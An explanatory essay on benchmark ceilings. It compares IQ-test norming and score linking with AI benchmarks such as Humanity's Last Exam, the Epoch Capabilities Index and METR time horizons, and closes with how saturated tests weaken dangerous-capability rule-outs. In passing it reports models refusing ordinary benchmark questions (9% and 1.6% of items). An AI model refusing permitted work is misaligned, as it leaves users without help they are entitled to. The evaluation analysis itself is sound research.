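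By the 1990s the standard version had a low ceiling, and too many people had become familiar with its puzzles. Each problem led to a separate revision. To address familiarity, a parallel version came out in 1998 with new puzzles that matched the old ones in difficulty, item by item. A given raw score should therefore mean the same on both versions, but the parallel version has the same low ceiling.

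The other problem was the ceiling. The standard version no longer separated the more able adolescents and young adults, as the Dutch army had found with its 40 matrices. The Standard Progressive Matrices Plus, published at the same time, was meant to separate them again. Pearson's *Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices (SPM) and Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Plus*, a page for buyers, describes its items as "more powerful" and notes that it keeps the format of five sets and sixty items. The identical format can mislead, because a score of 50 out of 60 takes more ability on the Plus than on the original, and raw scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

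Raven's 2, published in 2018, combines the standard and advanced versions with the coloured version for young children, so one test now covers a range of ability that used to require three.

Researchers who study change over time still need the old puzzles. *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide* (Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris, 2019) combines results from 744 samples and 202,468 people, published between 1950 and 2014, and excludes modified versions of the tests. If publishers had replaced the puzzles every ten years to keep up with the best test takers, the study would have had much less data to use.

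### Extending the norms instead of the test

A child can get the highest score in a norm table without earning every point on the test. On the WISC-V, the current Wechsler test for children, each subtest score has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the ordinary table stops at 19. A child who has just turned six reaches 19 on Similarities with 29 of the 46 possible points, so the ordinary table gives that child the same score as a six-year-old with 40 points.

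*Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) extended the table up to 28 for subtests and up to 210 for IQ and the other composite scores, without changing any questions. Among 108 highly gifted children, 43% got a higher full-scale IQ from the new table. The average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, but the highest score rose from 156 to 162.

This works much less well for older children, because they run out of questions. At about eleven and a half, full marks on Similarities gives a score of 23. These are the last few steps on Matrix Reasoning, which has 32 puzzles, at the same age:

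| Puzzles right | Extended score |
|---|---|
| 28 | 18 |
| 29 | 20 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 31 | 24 |
| 32 | 27 |

One lucky guess adds 2 or 3 points here, which is equivalent to 10 or 15 points on the IQ scale for that subtest.

The top of the table also depends on very few children. Only 16 of the 2,200 in the norm sample reached 150 on any composite score, and on a bell curve only one child in 20 million would have a full-scale IQ of 180 or more. So the highest entries must come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. The extended norms appeared five years after the test because psychologists first had to find enough gifted children who had taken it, and a five-year wait would be far too long for many AI benchmarks.

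### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Makers of AI benchmarks have mostly responded to low ceilings by writing harder questions. MMLU, from 2020, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has harder questions with up to ten options, which lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to about 10%. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions gathered from specialists in dozens of fields.

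| Benchmark | Released | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 86% in March 2023 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 73% | about 91% in mid-2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 53% in mid-2026 |

The 91% figure for MMLU-Pro is only a rough guide, because it comes from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark tracker whose numbers are not always consistent. MMLU-Pro never left much room for scores to rise, since the best model already scored 73% at launch.

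Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. OpenAI's o1 had the top score at launch with 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Within three weeks, Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, but the two scores are not directly comparable because deep research could look things up online and spend up to half an hour on a task. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, so the forecast was only slightly early. Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the other questions right.

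A benchmark that is very hard at first may still not last long. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder reports scores on that tier of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and about 88% for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.5 may not have been the best model on that tier at the time, but the improvement between the two Anthropic models took well under a year.

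### Hard questions are hard to check

Makers of hard benchmarks usually throw out any question that current models can answer, as Phan and colleagues did. This is sensible, but it raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model used for screening answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. The makers keep the 95 sound questions it missed. They also keep all 50 faulty ones, because the model's correct answers don't match the key, so over a third of the remaining questions are faulty. With a better model that answers 98% of the sound questions, they keep 19 sound questions and 50 faulty ones.

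Expert reviewers can catch many of these flaws, but they miss more as questions get harder. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and passed only 668 unchanged. It repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. This gain is a better measure of the damage to scores than the number of questions that didn't pass, because not every flaw lowers a model's score.

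Screening also lowers the launch scores. A model used for screening is bound to do badly on the finished benchmark, because the makers kept the questions it got wrong. Some of the early rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore have come from testing new models with different weaknesses.

The makers also need experts to write the questions. Scale AI, the data company that helped build Humanity's Last Exam, lists nearly 1,000 contributors and a $500,000 prize fund, which alone comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions. The makers may want to keep their questions secret, but they have to send them to a company's model to test it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions.

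### What Epoch AI would give up

By May 2026, Epoch AI considered it obsolete to build reasoning benchmarks the usual way, from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. It recommends dropping at least one of four requirements: that tasks be text-only, that they be short, that they be easy to grade, or that experts beat the models. It thinks each option leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks but takes more time and money.

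Adding pictures is the easiest way to make a benchmark harder. Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models got around 40%. People seemed able to do it in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no careful human baseline. One person can make a benchmark like this in a week, but it may not stay hard for long, since Epoch AI thinks visual reasoning is improving quickly. A model can also score low only because it misread the picture, and then the score doesn't show whether its reasoning has reached a limit.

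Longer tasks cost far more, mainly because of the human baseline. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two people do each one:

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

That is 80 working weeks for one person, or eight for a team of ten. At an assumed $300 an hour, it costs $960,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If a third of the attempts fail after the full 32 hours, getting two successful attempts per task takes 4,800 hours. Two people per task are still too few to show how much completion times vary. METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, needs baselines of this kind.

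Using longer texts doesn't by itself keep a test hard, either. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to keep track of a very long text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models scored below 40%. Epoch AI sees more promise in runs of many card games, where a player must improve from one game to the next, and in large software projects such as writing a good compiler.

A benchmark maker who gives up easy grading can use judges from existing institutions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with conference prizes, law reviews and short-story contests. However, judges are slow and they disagree. Prizes also bring back norm-referenced scoring, because whether a model's story wins depends on who else entered that year.

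Some tasks have no natural maximum score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up a numerical program, and a model that matches the best human programmer can still score higher. Such tasks largely avoid the ceiling problem, but they leave readers without a human standard for judging what a good score is.

### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematicians have plenty of questions that no expert can answer. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chose problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check. Because these problems have not been solved yet, a model can't have memorised the answers.

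Each problem is a useful test only once, because later models can learn its published solution in training. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have been an excellent test item in October 2026 but is now useless as one. Researchers can partly avoid this limitation by giving several models the same new problems at the same time. This shows which of those models is best, but not how next year's models compare with them.

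Failures are also hard to interpret. On an ordinary test, the maker knows that each question has an answer and roughly how many people can find it. An open problem may need one clever idea or fifty years of new theory. If a model solves 5 out of 20, the other 15 might be slightly too hard for it or impossible for anyone, so "25%" means very little. Epoch AI accepts that simple percentages may not suit these problems and treats each as a case study. The requirement that a computer can check the answer also favours mathematics and programming over, say, biology.

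### Easy questions asked sixteen times

The opposite approach is to ask easy questions and see whether a model gets them right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 of these questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

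They ran each question six times. From these runs they calculated the chance that four runs picked at random would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, the chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. With six correct runs the chance is 1. With five it is 5/15, or one third, and with three or fewer it is 0. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The rule is severe. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 runs on a family is right 96% of the time, but it scores 33% for that family.

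| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models, listed first in the table, average 86% in the last column. Like the extended norms, this scoring gets more information from the same questions. The first model's lead over the fifth grows from 2.2 points to 11.9. Some of that growth only reflects a stretched scale, because the margin of error on the lead also grows, from about 2.3 points to 7.7. But the lead is now larger than its margin of error, which it wasn't before.

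Most of the failures look like slips rather than missing skills, because a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. A single refusal also makes a model fail the whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

Another AI model sorted the wrong answers and classified about 73% of them as mistakes in reading pictures. More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on pictures. People, by contrast, did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and logic. So a question that is harder for people is not necessarily harder for a model.

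Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, with a median time of a minute and a half, so the human baseline took roughly 30 hours instead of 3,200. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. On the questions that made it into the benchmark, people were right 90.8% of the time. The best models therefore beat an average person on a single try.

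Nobody tested whether people could answer correctly 16 times in a row. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would do so about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because mistakes cluster on particular questions, but people might well fall short of the models' 86%. The models' figure is still useful to someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence that models are less reliable than people.

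These questions were also chosen because at least one screening model had failed each of them, so the results exaggerate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. There were five screening models at first and seven later. Six of the seven came from Google or Anthropic, and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, this selection may have helped OpenAI's models reach the top of the table. Choosing questions that models fail also carries the usual risk of collecting faulty ones. Of the 251 families that people found easy enough, an audit removed 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults.

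The questions were finished in July 2026, and by November the best model got nearly 98% of them right on a single try. The consistency score, at 92.4%, leaves more room for improvement, but not much.

Epoch AI doubts that such slips matter much in practice. It notes that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one trick question from GSM8K, and that some models have advised walking to a car wash to get the car cleaned, but it expects models to notice and correct most such mistakes in longer tasks. Kelly and colleagues gave the models one turn and no tools, so their results can't show whether the models would do so.

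## Can scores on old and new tests be put on one scale?

If one model scores 86% on MMLU and another scores 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, the percentages alone don't show which model is better because the tests are so different. Psychometricians handle this by linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale through shared items or shared test takers.

### Shared test takers and shared questions

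Suppose that 200 people take both an old test of 40 questions and a harder new test of 60. On the old test they average 24 right, with a standard deviation of 6. On the new one they average 30, with a standard deviation of 10. Somebody with 40 right on the new test is one standard deviation above the group's average, which corresponds to 30 on the old test. For any new score,

old-scale score = 24 + 6 × (new score − 30) / 10

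Publishers collect this kind of data when they give one group both editions of an IQ test. Under this formula, a person who answers all 60 questions correctly on the new test gets 42 on the old scale, although the old test had only 40 questions. The scale has to extend beyond the old maximum to cover ability that only the harder test can measure.

If the two groups took their tests twenty years apart, nobody has taken both, so the scores have to be linked through questions the tests share. For example, each test might have 40 questions, 20 of which appear on both.

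| Questions | Earlier group, average right | Later group, average right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 shared questions | 12 | 14 |
| 20 questions on that group's test only | 10 | 10 |

The later group did better on the same questions, so it seems to be more able. But it got only 10 of the new questions right, so they must be harder than the old ones. If the questions within each set are equally hard and have a discrimination of 1, the item response formula gives the difference in difficulty. A rise from 60% to 70% requires 0.44 more units of ability, so the new questions are 0.44 units harder.

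This comparison is valid only if the shared questions have not become easier or harder. Suppose schools began to teach the answers to five of the 20 shared questions, and the average score on those five rose from 3 to 5 while the average on the other fifteen stayed at 9. Judged by those fifteen alone, the two groups are equally able and the new questions are no harder than the old ones, so the five taught questions produced the whole apparent difference.

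### A correction in Norway and a new scale for the SAT

Norway's armed forces restandardized their mathematics test for conscripts in 1963. Researchers had to add 7.5 points to later scores to compare them with earlier ones. Without this correction, a real gain of 7.5 points between the earlier and later conscripts would have looked like no change.

Any error in the correction affects every comparison between scores from before and after 1963. If the right figure were 6 points, for example, every gain measured across that year would look 1.5 points too large, while comparisons within either period would still be correct. Adding the same number to every score also assumes that the new norms shifted the scores of strong and weak recruits equally.

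When the College Board recentered the SAT in 1995, it published full conversion tables so that colleges could convert old scores to the new scale. It had originally set the scale so that the test takers of 1941 averaged 500 on each half. By 1990 the averages had fallen to around 425 on the verbal half and 475 in mathematics, and the College Board reset both to 500. An old verbal score of 500 became 580, and an old mathematics score of 500 became 520.

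A single number like Norway's would not have worked for the SAT, because the right adjustment depended on the subject and the score. Although the SAT's change of scale was planned and well documented, it lowered the ceiling for verbal scores. Old verbal scores from 730 to 800 all became 800, so a college can convert an old 730 to a new 800 but can't convert a new 800 back to a single old score.

### Models as shared test takers

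Developers usually run a new model on many benchmarks, so the models themselves can serve as the shared test takers. Epoch AI uses this overlap to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted the item response curve to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, the counterpart of an item's discrimination.

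A toy case with two benchmarks and three models shows how the link works.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 90% | 25% |
| C | not tested | 75% |

Assume that both slopes are 0.1, and set model A at 100 points to fix the scale.

1. A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals A's capability, 100.

2. B scores 90% on it, which is odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, and dividing by the slope gives 22 points. B is at 122.

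3. B scores only 25% on the new benchmark, or odds of 1 to 3, so the new benchmark is 11 points harder than B is capable. Its difficulty is 133.

4. C scores 75% on the new benchmark, which puts it 11 points above that difficulty, at 144.

C scores 44 points higher than A, although the two have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists such comparisons among the index's advantages.

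The toy case works only because it assumes the slopes. If the new benchmark's slope were 0.2, C would be 11 points ahead of B instead of 22. Without that assumption, there are five unknowns (three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes, minus the two choices that fix the scale) and only four scores. Estimating the slopes as well requires more models with scores on both benchmarks.

Those scores also have to be well away from 0% and 100%. With a slope of 0.1, an increase from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.4 points, while an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 7. At that level, one lucky answer in 100 could shift the model's estimate by 7 points and also affect the estimates for everything linked through it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes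 together and reports each model's capability as a single figure with a range.

### What is one ECI point?

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. What a point means in practice depends on the benchmark, because each benchmark's slope determines how much a point changes the odds of success. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and the ARC-AGI puzzles.

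| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Effect of 10 ECI points on the odds of success | × 2.2 | × 8.2 |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models better than one with a shallow slope, but it saturates sooner.

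As with IQ, differences between scores are useful, but ratios are meaningless. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However, that equality results largely from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve.

The assumption matters for the index's main finding about the pace of progress. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models before them. The scale would have to be badly stretched at the top to produce that difference by itself. Still, the early models took mostly older benchmarks, so their scores can be compared with those of 2026 models only through the links between benchmarks.

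The index also updates old scores whenever new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the September data and 162 in a later comparison in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Unlike an old IQ score in a school file, an ECI score can become more accurate over time, so anyone who quotes one should give the date.

Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's trend line, extended beyond the data, rises from about 165 at the start of September to 167 in late October, so Astra's score was not very surprising. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the two models in the title led the index. Hong tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A common scale ranks the models, but the score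 a job requires still has to be worked out separately.

### Measuring tasks by human time

The research organisation METR measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, so it can put tasks on one scale without using models' results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours.

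METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who try them have about five years' experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 hours counts as 4 hours long. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length.

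The calculation is simplest for a model whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If h is its time horizon and t is the length of a task, both in hours, then

chance of success = h / (h + t)

A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. It might have an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task, but the chance of success falls faster with task length for some models than for others, and METR estimates each model's curve from the data.

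GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task, and running the same task six times provides much less information than running six different tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model that can just manage 2-minute tasks therefore needs only slightly more ability to manage half-hour ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier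 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed a task would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

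The growth rate would change if the error were larger on long tasks than on short ones. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such a difference, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

### Twelve hours, or sixty-six

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a nearly saturated set of tasks and advises against taking the 12 hours literally. The lower bound is less than half the estimate, while the upper bound is more than five times the estimate. One would expect this asymmetry near a ceiling, because METR had plenty of tasks to establish that the model was at least fairly good but very few to establish where it would fail.

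The upper end, 66 hours, comes from extending the curve to more than twice the length of the longest task METR had tested. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite had about 230 tasks, none of which took people more than 30 hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which would reduce 12 hours to about 8.

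A handful of long tasks can't locate a horizon precisely. Suppose that a suite has five tasks of 20 hours each, and apply the simple formula to those five alone:

| 20-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 80 hours |
| 5 of 5 | no upper limit |

METR fits the curve to all of its tasks at once, so one result matters less than it does in the table, but the table is close to the real situation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

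The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so nobody could tell from the suite whether the best model of spring 2026 could do two days of work or a week's. The overlap doesn't prove that the models were equally capable, because they attempted the same tasks and much of the uncertainty about those tasks affects both estimates in the same way.

### The suite of November 2026

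METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version nearly saturated. The suite's successor appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on abilities relevant to automating AI research. METR had added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

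The longer tasks again left models some room to score higher. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

This roughly agrees with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points matched about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring because METR estimates difficulty from how long people take to do the work, while the ECI estimates it from models' scores. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be, since both rely heavily on work that a computer can check.

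The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the evaluations and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For very long tasks, METR often has to estimate how long people would take instead of timing them. Cotra had already mentioned this problem with the older suite, and it matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose the best model has a 10-hour horizon on tasks METR has timed, and eight months later a new model has a 40-hour horizon on tasks whose times METR has estimated. The horizon would seem to have doubled twice, or once every four months. If people would need only half the estimated time, the new model's horizon is 20 hours. The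 horizon then doubled only once in eight months, and progress was half as fast as it seemed.

### When a link drifts

Leaked questions can distort a link between benchmarks, much as item drift distorts one between IQ tests. Suppose that model B in the toy case had seen some of the old benchmark's answers and would have scored 75% without them instead of 90%. Correcting for the leak lowers B's position from 122 to 111, the new benchmark's difficulty from 133 to 122, and model C's position from 144 to 133, even though the leak affected only B.

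Such errors accumulate over a longer chain of benchmarks. If each link has an independent random error of 3 points, the typical error after four links is 3 × √4, or 6 points, because some of the errors cancel. If leaks inflate the score by 3 points at every link, the errors don't cancel and add up to 12 points. The ECI is safer than a simple chain because many models connect each pair of benchmarks, which reduces random error. But this doesn't help if most new models had the older benchmarks in their training data.

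Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train towards particular benchmarks and that the index then overestimates their models. Epoch runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards. This guards against developers who publish only their best results, but a model that has memorised the answers will do well on an independent run too.

Linking tests through human completion times protects METR from part of this problem. A leaked task can inflate the horizon of the model that saw it, but the task's human completion time stays the same, so the error doesn't spread to other models. METR also keeps about 85% of its tasks private and checks suspicious runs for cheating. However, human times can also change. A programming job that took eight hours in 2024 may take five with better software tools, and in a suite that mixes old and new timings, an hour would then represent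 different amounts of work.

Tests also can't be put on one scale when too few results connect them. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

### One number for several abilities

Putting every benchmark on one scale makes sense if one ability dominates all of them. The studies of a general factor in benchmark scores give some support for this, although release date and model size account for part of the pattern. Lee's figures show what a single number leaves out:

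| Model | Overall ECI | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software. Adding more mathematics benchmarks to the index would therefore probably widen Astra's overall lead, and adding more programming ones could reverse it. The 170 means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. It doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense.

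A specialised model can get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, so Epoch AI publishes separate scales for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity scale in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a security flaw. A narrower scale fits its subject better but has fewer benchmarks to link.

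A time horizon has the same limitation. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a working week in software might have a horizon of an hour or less in some other occupation.

### Above the hardest task

The ECI has no maximum score, and Epoch AI can extend it upwards by adding a harder benchmark, as long as some models get middling scores on both the new benchmark and the old ones. But the index couldn't place a model that scored, say, 99% on all 41 benchmarks. The formula would be consistent with almost any high capability, and the rule about scores between 10% and 90% would exclude the model from the index.

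The uncertainty starts growing well before that point. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, has a 90% interval 3.6 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Its width of 6.4 points equals more than five months of progress at the current rate. Some of the increase comes from the choice of scale, which fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, so uncertainty grows with distance from that score.

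METR can add a longer task even if no model has done both it and the old ones, but it needs people who can finish the task, or at least a credible estimate of how long they would take. It can't measure a human time for a problem that no person has ever solved. METR still learns something about the upper limit of models' time horizons when they all fail a 200-hour task, but if a model solves the longest task in the suite, METR can report only a minimum, as it did with "at least 16 hours".

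## What can be said about dangerous capabilities once the tests are saturated?

A result such as "at least 16 hours" helps someone who wants to know how much work a model can do, but it doesn't help a developer show that a model can't do something dangerous, because that requires an upper limit. Developers used to get upper limits from tests that models failed, but the best models no longer fail enough of them.

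### The rule-out argument

A rule-out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that could do the dangerous thing would pass a certain easier test.

2. The testers gave the model the tools, time and instructions it needed to do its best.

3. The model tried.

4. It failed.

5. So it can't do the dangerous thing.

Because of the first premise, evaluators don't have to test a dangerous capability directly. They can ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol instead of asking it to make a biological weapon. When a model passes, the fourth premise is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. That doesn't mean the model is dangerous, because very few of the many people who can find a mistake in a protocol could make a weapon.

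Suppose that a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. A harmless one would pass 60% of the time, because the test is much easier than the real thing. By Bayes' rule,

chance of danger after a failure = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 3%

chance of danger after a pass = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 28%

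A pass is only mildly worrying, though a failure would have been very reassuring. Once almost every new model passes, harmless or not, a pass leaves the estimate close to the original 20%, and the developer has to defend that figure on other grounds.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failures were never strong evidence either, because of the second premise. In one set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If a poor set-up halves both chances of passing in the example above, a failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%.

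Such gaps are not rare. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reports that METR measured a score of 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks, while Anthropic measured 0.21. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on the only AI research test it used, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

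Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities. That seems right if a limit has to be certain, but a model's failure after testers have made a serious effort is still evidence of one. They also acknowledge that, for misuse by people, testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting results out of a model. That is harder when the attacker is a hostile government than when it is an amateur.

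### How Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew its tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model needed its AI Safety Level 4 safeguards. For research automation, the threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Because the model had saturated most of the automated tests of this ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and concluded that the model could not do the job.

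Some scores were far too high for the tests to reassure anybody. One task measures how many times faster a model can make a piece of code run. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up. The task's threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its junior researchers, and argued from this that the risk of the model automating any kind of research was very low. The second step is a separate assumption, because a model might do poorly at a junior researcher's job, which involves a lot of unclear instructions, and still automate most of a narrower field where a computer can check the results.

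The grounds for later decisions on research automation varied from model to model:

| Model | Main grounds for judging the threshold not crossed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Staff survey |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Well below Anthropic's engineers, and improving at the expected rate |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not close to replacing research staff, and no dramatic acceleration due to AI |

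Only the case for Sonnet 5 depends directly on test scores, and it is a comparison with Mythos 5. Anthropic argues that a model weaker than Mythos 5 can't have crossed a threshold that Mythos 5 had not crossed. The logic is sound, but any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. Improvement "at the expected rate" is also weak grounds for ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold, since it can cross one while exactly on trend.

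METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit. It still thought the model probably could not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks reliably and without help. METR based this judgment partly on the kind of mistakes the model made. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Such observations are informative, but there is no established method for converting them into a level of ability.

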